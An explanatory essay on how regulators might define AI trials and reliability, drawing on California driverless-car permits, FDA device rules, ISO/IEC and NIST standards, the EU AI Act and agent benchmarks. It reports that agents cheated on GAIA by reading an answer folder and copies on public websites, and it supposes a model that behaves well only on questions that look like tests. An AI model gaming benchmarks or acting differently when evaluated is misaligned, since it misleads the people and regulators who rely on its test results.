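California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing a self-driving vehicle with a human at the wheel, testing it without one, and deploying it. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require manufacturers to complete these phases in order. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each testing phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

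Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whether a drive is a test depends on who operates the car and why. Only the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees can conduct testing, and their purpose must be to assess, demonstrate and validate the system. The manufacturer has to identify each vehicle and test driver, state the software version, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It may carry members of the public but cannot charge them.

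The earlier definition of deployment, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, listed public use, sale, lease, paid transport and other commercial availability outside a testing programme. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* now defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside a DMV-authorised testing programme. A company without a testing permit therefore cannot claim to be between testing and deployment.

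A testing permit lasts two years, and the rules set no limit on renewals. The ban on fares discourages permanent testing, since a robotaxi company earns nothing from rides until it finishes testing. AI companies have no such incentive to finish testing when they can sell subscriptions to a preview.

Software updates complicate any rule based on stages, because a company can finish testing one version and then ship another. California deals with this by requiring autonomous vehicle companies to get a permit modification for certain changes. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, lists seven such changes, ranging from the level of automation to the days on which the vehicles operate. For each modification, the company must meet further mileage requirements and update its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the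 system is safe enough.

### Tesla's "beta"

Tesla tested the limits of California's earlier rules in October 2020, when it began giving a "beta" of its Full Self-Driving software to a limited number of employees and customers. The rules covered cars at Levels 3 to 5 on a standard industry scale, where the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. According to Land Line, the DMV did not regulate Level 2 systems, which can steer and control the car's speed but need a human to supervise.

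Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in January 2021 that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. After a March call with Tesla's engineers, DMV officials wrote in a memo that "Tesla is at Level 2 currently" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2021). Electrek reports that Tesla asked for an exemption from test reporting because drivers had to supervise the beta at all times, and that the DMV agreed. The software's current abilities kept it out of the testing rules, although the word "beta" suggested a test.

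State senator Lena Gonzalez then wrote to the DMV to ask for its assessment of the "FSD beta trials", whether they endangered the public, and what it would do if they did. In January 2022, the DMV said it was revisiting its decision. If it had reclassified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose all their crashes on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

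Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argued for reclassification in Robohub's *California's AV testing rules apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2022). Smith distinguished what a system's developer thinks it can do now (its functional level) from what the developer hopes it will eventually do (its aspirational level). Every driverless car under test needs a human because it cannot yet drive safely alone. If that need made it a Level 2 car, the rules for testing with a driver would cover nothing. Tesla had also chosen the customers, told them that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and acknowledged that it could not test every configuration in-house.

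One reasonable reply, which Smith himself had made in 2016 about Tesla's older Autopilot software, is that Tesla's customers are on the road mainly because they want to go somewhere. Similarly, users of a chatbot preview want an answer, and the company gets test data as a by-product. Smith thought Tesla's limited beta had changed the balance between these purposes, because Tesla gave the software to those particular drivers in order to develop it.

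The 2026 rules move towards Smith's position. They cover a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, which could include one that still needs supervision. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* adds that officials may classify a car using demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. A maker's description of its product therefore does not determine how the car is classified, although officials may find it harder to prove a company's goal than to observe what a car does.

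The California DMV separately challenged the names Tesla used. Tesla's lawyers argued that "full self-driving" capability meant what the cars would do after future updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The DMV rejected that defence in December 2025. Its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), described "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as misleading names for features that needed a driver. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name. The DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) records that Tesla avoided a suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. The case was about what buyers would believe, so it did not decide whether Tesla's customers had been test drivers.

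### Investigational medical devices

Part 812 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations lets companies test unapproved medical devices on patients under an investigational device exemption. The sponsor, usually the manufacturer, proposes a study. If the device poses a significant risk, both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects, must approve the study. For most other devices, the board's approval is enough. Patients must normally give informed consent, and the device carries a warning that US law limits it to investigational use.

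The exemption ends when the study does, and the company then needs whatever clearance or approval the device requires before selling it. Several restrictions discourage a company from continuing the study indefinitely. It may not promote the device, test the market for it, charge more than it needs to recover its costs, or "unduly prolong" the investigation. "Unduly prolong" is vague, but an inspector can check the price against the company's costs.

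The FDA has also had trouble with a label that companies apply themselves, "For Research Use Only." Makers of diagnostic tests can sell products with this label without the agency's clearance, but some laboratories used such products to diagnose patients. In 2013 guidance, the FDA said it would consider how a maker markets and distributes a product as well as its label.

### Who decides that a product is a test

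| | Who decides | What ends the test | What discourages permanent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU real-world test | Provider proposes, authority approves | End of the plan | Six months, with one extension |
| California driverless car | Maker applies, DMV issues a permit | Deployment permit, expiry or revocation | No fares; renewal every two years |
| US investigational device | Sponsor proposes; review board and, for significant risks, FDA approve | End of the study | No promotion or profit; no undue delay |
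| AI company's "preview" | Provider alone | Provider's decision | No general rule |

A law that relied on an AI company's own label would be easy to evade by changing the label. If calling a model "beta" triggered a permit requirement, even honest companies would have a reason to drop the label, and users would lose a useful warning.

Lawmakers can avoid the problem by defining a trial by facts that an inspector can check. Suppose a law exempted a chatbot for six months if no more than 5,000 people used it, all of them had agreed to take part, and none of them paid. An inspector could check those conditions against the company's account records, consent forms and receipts. The company would know before launch whether it qualified, and renaming the product would make no difference. The cap on users would also limit the harm. If the chatbot seriously misled one user in 1,000 each week, that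 would be about 5 people a week in a trial of 5,000, compared with 10,000 in a service with 10 million users.

Each condition has gaps. A whole school may share one account, and a developer that supplies other companies' apps may not know how many people use its model. Once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, it cannot count the users or recall the copies, so it cannot end the trial. Consent protects only the people who give it. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with Tesla's beta, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may never have used it.

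The imaginary law would also exempt a bad chatbot with 4,000 testers but not an excellent one with 6,000. Capping the number of testers makes sense as a way to limit exposure, but officials still need grounds for deciding when a product may leave the trial. Test mileage is easy to count, but a car can complete 50,000 miles while driving badly. The DMV has stopped collecting data on how often the automation disengaged, which was also easy to count, because the data included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety.

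Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injury. Covington points out that the rules do not define the phrase, and the DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving. California can therefore tell more easily whether a car is in testing than whether it is ready for deployment. A chatbot regulator would face the same difficulty when deciding how reliable a product must be to leave its trial.

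## How laws and technical standards define reliability

A regulator deciding how reliable a chatbot must be could start from the definitions engineers already use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards for information technology, including AI. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Companies can test many products against the ISO and IEC definitions of reliability, but only after someone specifies what the product is for.

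### Reliability in engineering

The technical specification *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC TS 5723, 2022) defines reliability in the usual engineering way: a reliable item does what it is required to do, "without failure", over a set time interval and in stated conditions. A pump built for clean water may run for years in a waterworks but seize within a day in a sandy river. Engineers would not call the pump unreliable for seizing there, because sand was not among its stated conditions.

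Engineers often express reliability as a probability. If failures come at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4* (2024), which sketches a planned standard on AI reliability, describes software that applied business rules in a banking product. The developers had tested it extensively without measuring its reliability, which turned out to be a 1 in 100 million chance of running for an hour without failing. At a steady rate, that means about 18 failures an hour. They then aimed for an 85% chance of running for 24 hours without a failure, or roughly one failure every six days, and found 45 more potential failures to fix.

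### Definitions for AI

ISO and IEC's terminology standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, defines reliability more briefly, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Electropedia's *reliability* (2020), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, gives the same definition for internet-connected devices and attributes it to a 2018 standard, so the definition predates ChatGPT. It omits the time interval and the conditions, but applying it still requires knowing what somebody intended. ISO and IEC have also drafted an amendment on generative AI to the terminology standard, and voting on it closed in November 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025).

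Another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, sorts the qualities of an AI system into groups. The first edition came out in 2023, and CEN, Europe's standards committee, adopted it unchanged as *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). A draft of the second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems*, divides reliability into faultlessness, availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. It puts giving correct results in a different group, "functional suitability", and includes a note that AI systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances.

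The draft defines robustness as how well a system can maintain its level of correctness "under any circumstances". By this definition, a chatbot that got 40% of its answers wrong would be very robust if its error rate stayed the same in every language and however users worded their questions.

It is less clear whether a false answer makes a chatbot unreliable. One clause of ISO/IEC 22989 describes a reliable AI system as one that gives the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly". *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), ISO/IEC's formal proposal for a planned standard, includes this clause, but under the proposal a reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is "factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust". New York's MyCity chatbot gave ten staff members the same false answer about housing vouchers. The chatbot was not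 "consistently correct", but an assessor following the proposal might record no failure, because the software ran and answered every time.

The conflict goes away once someone defines what counts as a failure. The outline describes an AI assistant that reads users' emails and calendars and proposes client meetings. Its job is to propose meetings that people can attend, so an overlapping or otherwise incorrect meeting is a reliability failure. The standard that would explain how to measure such failures was still a working draft in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026).

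The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) borrowed the TS 5723 definition of reliability for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of version 1.0, treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other features of trustworthy AI. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". NIST describes reliability as a goal for "overall correctness" under the conditions of expected use, so false answers count against a system's reliability. It also asks developers to report accuracy together with realistic test sets that represent those conditions. NIST is now revising the framework.

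### A spam filter and a chatbot

All of these definitions depend on a required function, and most also depend on stated conditions. A company can specify both for a spam filter, but for a general-purpose chatbot they remain mostly unspecified.

| Part of the definition | Spam filter | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Required function | Separate wanted mail from spam | Answer questions, write code, draft letters, chat and much else |
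| Failure | Wanted mail in the spam folder, or spam in the inbox | Depends on the task |
| Conditions | One company's incoming mail | Almost any user, language or subject |
| Time interval | One month | Depends on how long somebody relies on it |

No spam filter is perfect, so the company must also decide how many mistakes it will accept. If it receives 60,000 wanted messages and 40,000 spam messages in a month, it might accept a filter that loses up to 60 wanted messages and lets through up to 800 spam messages. Two assessors checking the same month's mail should get similar counts, though they may disagree about whether a few newsletters are spam. The result will become outdated as spammers change their methods, which is why the definition includes a time interval and conditions.

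A chatbot's accuracy depends on what people ask it. Imagine one that answers 98% of cooking questions correctly but only 70% of questions about tenancy law. On a recipe site, where 90% of the questions are about cooking and the rest about tenancy, it is right 95.2% of the time. On a housing charity's site with the opposite mix, it is right 72.8% of the time. If a law required 90% accuracy, the same model would pass on one site and fail on the other. Its developer could not tell before release whether it would pass, because that depends on who adopts it.

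Lawmakers could address this by prescribing a standard mix of questions, much as regulators measure the fuel consumption of different cars on the same test cycle. Those figures help buyers compare cars even though drivers, like chatbot users, differ. But in choosing the mix, officials would also be choosing which use of the chatbot to measure. If tenancy law made up 1% of the test, a chatbot could get every tenancy question wrong and still score 99%, which would give tenants false reassurance.

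The engineering definition works much better for a product built on a general-purpose model, such as the meeting assistant, because the product has a specific task. Its reliability can still depend on the model developer's decisions. The ISO/IEC outline describes a product that always uses the latest version of a commercial language model. Newer versions have improved the product's performance, but some changes have also stopped the model from producing output in the format the product needs. The outline treats this as a reliability failure of the product, although for the model it is a matter of quality or adaptability. A ministry that tested only the model could miss the failure.

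### "Reliable" in government policy

Several governments referred to reliability in policy documents before India's 2024 advisory. The ISO/IEC proposal lists ten national and regional texts, in which reliability has different roles.

South Korea's 2019 national AI strategy called for a quality management system to verify reliability and so prevent AI from malfunctioning. The strategy treats reliability as a policy aim, and its wording sets no consequence for an AI system that falls short. In December 2023, Canada's privacy commissioner told organisations that use generative AI to evaluate whether a tool is reliable for its intended purpose. This assigns the evaluation to the organisation that chose the use, which can test the tool on the questions its own staff or customers ask, something the model's developer often cannot do.

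In 2021, three years before the IT ministry's advisory, the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published principles for responsible AI that required a system to be reliable before deployment. The requirement appeared only in a statement of principles, and a company could meet it by deciding for itself whether its system was good enough.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has gone further and made performance a binding requirement for some systems. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The Act sets no minimum score, but the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

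Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, a system is high-risk because of its use, either as a stand-alone tool in a field such as employment or credit assessment, or as part of a product such as a medical device. A company can therefore find out whether Article 15 applies without measuring its system's reliability, as it would have had to do under India's clause.

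The Act also deals with the missing function and conditions by judging a high-risk system against its intended purpose, meaning the use and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A tool for ranking applicants for nursing jobs, for example, has a function, a group of people it will assess and a recognisable kind of mistake. Because sales materials count, a provider cannot easily advertise a tool for hiring and then deny in the small print that hiring is its purpose.

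A general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could use it to rank job applicants. A company that turns it into a recruitment tool normally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 15. The company may then have to vouch for the accuracy of a product whose most important component it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

The developer of the underlying model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on the computing power used in training, must also evaluate and reduce those risks and protect the model against theft and attack. Cybersecurity is the only one of Article 15's three properties that the Act directly requires of general-purpose models, and it requires it only of those with systemic risk. Developers do not have to reach or declare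 an appropriate level of accuracy for a general-purpose model as such. A chatbot that is not a high-risk system could answer half of its users' legal questions wrongly without breaching Article 15.

### Who decides what is "appropriate"

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it said providers needed flexibility in meeting the requirements so that they could take account of technical and scientific progress. A fixed score might be out of date within a year or two, and it would be hard to find one that suited both essay-marking systems and systems that control a power grid. NIST's framework similarly leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment, because the right balance depends on the context and the values at stake.

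These are good reasons for not putting one number in the Act, but weaker reasons for letting each provider choose its own, which the word "appropriate" largely allows. Providers have to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose, so every high-risk system should have a numerical pass mark, set by its provider. For most of the stand-alone uses, the provider also assesses whether the system complies with the Act.

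The choice of metric can matter as much as the pass mark. Software that watches for cheating in exams is high-risk under the Act. If 100 out of 10,000 students cheat, a program that never accuses anybody is right about 9,900 of them, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A program that catches 80 of the cheaters but also accuses 300 honest students is 96.8% accurate. A school that compared only these declared figures would buy the useless program, and it could not tell from the 96.8% figure that most of the accused students were innocent. NIST recommends that developers consider rates of false positives and false negatives, which would expose both problems.

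A provider does not have complete freedom, because authorities can ask for its test records and order it to correct a system that does not comply. If it declares 95% accuracy and an inspector measures 80% under the same conditions, the inspector has a strong case. Acting against a provider that honestly declared 80% and argued that this was appropriate would be much harder, because the inspector would need an outside benchmark for that kind of system, such as the performance of competing products or of the people who did the job before. The Act leaves most of this detail to technical standards.

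### The unfinished European standards

The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate subjects in the request. Once the EU has formally recognised such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies may comply another way, but they must then show that they meet the requirement.

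The work is late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. The first standard to take effect, which covers how a provider organises its quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It may help an inspector check whether a company has an orderly procedure for testing its software, but a company that follows one can still produce an inaccurate system.

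CEN and CENELEC have reorganised their work on accuracy, which they originally planned to cover in the same standard as robustness, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, dates that combined standard to May 2025. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) told companies that it would be the basis for evaluating both properties. The committee has since given its number to a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, includes drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight in the same series, but none on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened separate projects for an accuracy standard and a robustness standard.

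StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope of the accuracy draft as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in general. The scope doesn't mention a numerical minimum or rule one out. A useful minimum seems unlikely in a document that is "not specific to any particular sector", because the same figure would have to suit exam software, credit scoring and medical devices. The standard could still limit a provider's discretion by prescribing how to choose a metric, how to build a test set and which error rates to report. The exam software's provider could then no longer advertise 96.8% without disclosing the 300 false accusations.

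Article 15 does not yet apply, partly because the standards are delayed. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that lawmakers wanted the necessary standards and other support to be in place first.

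The standards may not be ready even by the new dates. The Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case they miss the 2027 deadline, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. Guidelines could help providers decide what level of accuracy is appropriate, but following them would not give providers the presumption of conformity that comes with a recognised standard.

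## What reliability evaluations of language models measure

Researchers have begun measuring the reliability of AI systems without waiting for the standards bodies. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. They accept that the engineering definition of reliability does not yet fit agents, for much the same reasons it does not fit general-purpose chatbots. Failure is even harder to define for an agent because it can reach the right result by breaking a rule along the way. The team therefore measured several kinds of behaviour that matter to safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They call this a working measure and do not claim to have redefined reliability.

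### Two models with the same accuracy

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of tasks a model gets right. Suppose Model A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while Model B has an 80% chance of solving each task every time it tries. Both models have an accuracy of 80%.

The Princeton team's measure of outcome consistency distinguishes Model A from Model B. The team runs each task several times, finds the share of runs that succeed (p), and calculates (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. The model's score is the average across tasks. Model A scores 1, and Model B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

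| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Chance of five successes in five attempts at a random task | 80% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

An airline that lets a model issue refunds without supervision would prefer Model A, because the airline could find the 20 tasks the model fails and give them to its staff. A programmer who can test each attempt and try again might prefer Model B, which will almost certainly succeed within five tries.

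A model that fails every task every time has perfect outcome consistency. New York's MyCity chatbot gave ten identical wrong answers about housing vouchers, which would have received a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that low outcome consistency would have given early warning of the chatbot's problems, which may be true of other questions.

As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its consistency must also approach the maximum. The lowest possible score for outcome consistency is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. This gives some support to an objection the Princeton team discusses, that capable models will become reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. The team replies that the objection holds only near 100% accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. This reply is convincing for general-purpose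 models, which people keep trying on harder work, but weaker for a product with one fixed task, on which accuracy could eventually approach 100%.

### Robustness, calibration and safety

Consistency, one of the study's four dimensions, also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical one is hard to budget for, even if it gets the right answer both times.

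The team scores robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", the agent scores 0.75. The team makes the same calculation for faults, such as an unresponsive tool, and for format changes, such as a different way of writing dates. A weak agent can still count as robust, since a fall from 20% to 19% gives a score of 0.95.

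Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. One part of it is calibration, or how closely that confidence matches the agent's accuracy. To score calibration, the team groups tasks by the agent's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the gaps with more weight on larger groups, and subtracts the result from 1. In one of the team's examples, a code-checking agent is right in only 55% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. A company that automatically blocked any change the agent was at least 85% sure was faulty would block a lot of good code.

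An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the failures. The team also measures discrimination, which is how often an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. A third measure, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, averages the squared difference between confidence and result, and (in the team's version) subtracts that average from 1. The agent that always reports 70% gets 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures gets 0.97.

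The fourth dimension in the study, safety, covers only how often an agent breaks set rules, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity, and how much harm the breaches could do. The team multiplies the share of tasks with a breach by the breaches' average severity and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.975. Even with a score that high, the 5% could include a deleted database. To avoid hiding rare disasters in an average, the team reports safety separately from its overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

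### Testing 15 models

The evaluation covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. Each also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles refunds, booking changes and cancellations for an airline's simulated customers.

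The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Such errors distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the team dropped the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost all the agents.

Every agent did each task five times under identical conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where it could, which removed most of the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. It then gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

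Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. But on GAIA, the agents did not become much better at identifying which tasks they would fail, and some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team thinks this may be because a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs vary more. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some were much more sensitive than others to changes in wording. The most common rule violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

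The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one piece of surrounding software for each, and the team says other software could produce a very different profile. The language model that judges safety can be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, since variety is a fault in an agent that issues refunds but a benefit in one that suggests names for a café. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings people use to get the best results. Running each task only five times also makes an inconsistent model look more consistent than it is, because runs sometimes agree by chance. Model B would average about 0.49 in such a test, compared with its true score of 0.36.

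As of late November 2026, the study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, had no results for later models. The finding of small gains therefore does not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

The dashboard also describes two corrections to the team's earlier work. Four readers pointed out an error in the original formula for outcome consistency, which gave a score of 0 to any task that did not turn out the same way in every run. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 under the old formula and gets 0.36 under the new one. The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA, because they had access to a folder containing the answers, and many went straight to public websites that had copies. The team blocked both routes. A legislature that had copied the original formula into a statute would have had to amend the statute to fix the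 mistake, so a law would do better to name a property and leave the formula to a document that officials can revise quickly.

### Tests of factual knowledge

Other evaluations test whether models answer factual questions correctly. OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, has more than 4,000 short questions, each with a single correct answer. It grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The third category matters because a wrong answer can mislead someone, while "I don't know" at least tells them to look elsewhere.

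Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a newer test of the same kind, covers subjects including law, health, business and software. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and models have to answer without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis reports three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.
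- **Hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. The rest of those are partial answers and refusals.
- **Net score** gives a point for each correct answer, takes one away for each wrong answer, and gives nothing for a refusal. It runs from −100 to 100.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on net score, with 67. Net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because the rate is calculated only over the 21% of questions it does not get right. If a law limited "the hallucination rate" to 20%, the same answers would exceed the limit by this definition but meet it if the rate were calculated over all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all the questions.

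Scores on this test have risen quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score on the first version, 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Developers can also reduce hallucination without giving up accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This progress is much faster than what the Princeton team found in agents, though the tasks are different and the periods only partly overlap.

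Removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores even though the models had not changed. If a law had set a pass mark on the test without specifying the version, some of them could have become illegal when the new version was released. The new version seems hard to cheat on by memorising published questions, because across 86 models, scores on the public questions were almost identical to those on questions that Artificial Analysis keeps private.

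A score also depends on the setup tested. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used a "fallback" feature that can pass messages flagged for safety reasons to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback operated in about 8% of tasks across the main set of tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so some answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8. The score of 79% for Fable 5.2 also comes from a version with fallback, running at its highest level of reasoning effort. Customers who choose a cheaper setting may get different results. A chatbot that can search the web may be right much more often than its score on a test of memory suggests.

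### Scoring "I don't know"

Which of two Claude models ranks higher depends on how refusals are scored. On the earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 was 67.2% accurate and Fable 5 was 65.4% accurate, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Fable 5.1 attempted more of the questions it could not answer, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to 23.8% of all questions, and Fable 5 to 22.0%.

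Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If each wrong answer deducts one point, the two models tie with net scores of about 43. If each deducts three points, Fable 5 scores higher.

The differences are larger between models that behave less alike. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2's results with those of two imaginary models, one cautious and one that refuses almost everything. For each penalty, the score is the percentage of correct answers minus the penalty times the percentage of wrong ones.

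| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model | Model that mostly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 60% | 5% |
| Wrong | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Refused or partial | 9% | 38% | 94% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 5% | 1% |
| Score, no penalty | 79 | 60 | 5 |
| Score, 1-point penalty | 67 | 58 | 4 |
| Score, 3-point penalty | 43 | 54 | 2 |
| Score, 9-point penalty | −29 | 42 | −4 |

Fable 5.2 ranks first when the penalty is one point and last when it is nine. Under a law that used only the hallucination rate, the model that mostly refuses would rank first. Artificial Analysis counts both accuracy and avoiding hallucination in its overall ranking of models, at 10% and 5% of the total.

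The penalty for a wrong answer also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering gains it 0.2 points on average with a one-point penalty but loses it 0.6 with a three-point penalty. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points, and 90% for nine. Kalai and colleagues, whose 2025 paper attributed hallucination partly to tests that reward guessing, proposed that testers state the penalty in their instructions.

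Fable 5.2 would probably refuse more often if its instructions mentioned a nine-point penalty, so the −29 in the table may be too low. A regulator should therefore tell developers the penalty in advance, and a developer may then tune its model to that penalty. This tuning is welcome if the model learns to identify questions it can't answer correctly, but less so if it does this only when a question looks like part of a test.

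### Is some error unavoidable?

Several mathematical results suggest that language models must make some mistakes, but these results rest on assumptions, and none shows that a chatbot has to be wrong at any particular rate.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published one of these results in 2023. They studied models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained further as chatbots. They focused on arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other information. Statisticians can use the number of things that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, the text probably leaves out many others.

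A model that accurately reproduces the patterns of its training text will produce birthdays for people the text never mentions, because new birthdays keep appearing in ordinary text. Since the training text doesn't contain these people's birthdays, most of the dates the model gives for them will be wrong. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, roughly a fifth of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong, even if the training text has no errors.

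Kalai and Vempala call such a model "calibrated", meaning that its probabilities for producing statements match how often such statements occur, whatever confidence it expresses to a user. The Princeton team measured a different kind of calibration. Kalai and Vempala's result does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training text, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule. It also need not hold for a finished chatbot, because later training can teach the model to decline to answer and a search tool can find the date.

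Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no model can avoid hallucination on all possible inputs. In simplified form, the proof starts with a numbered list of every possible model and a numbered list of questions. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 says, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 says, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The full proof also shows that each model can be wrong on infinitely many questions.

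The proof applies to computer programs in general, so it would also apply to a better kind of neural network. But its "correct answers" are constructed so that the models get them wrong, and may have nothing to do with questions people ask. The proof also counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It gives no error rate for tenancy law, medicine or any other real subject.

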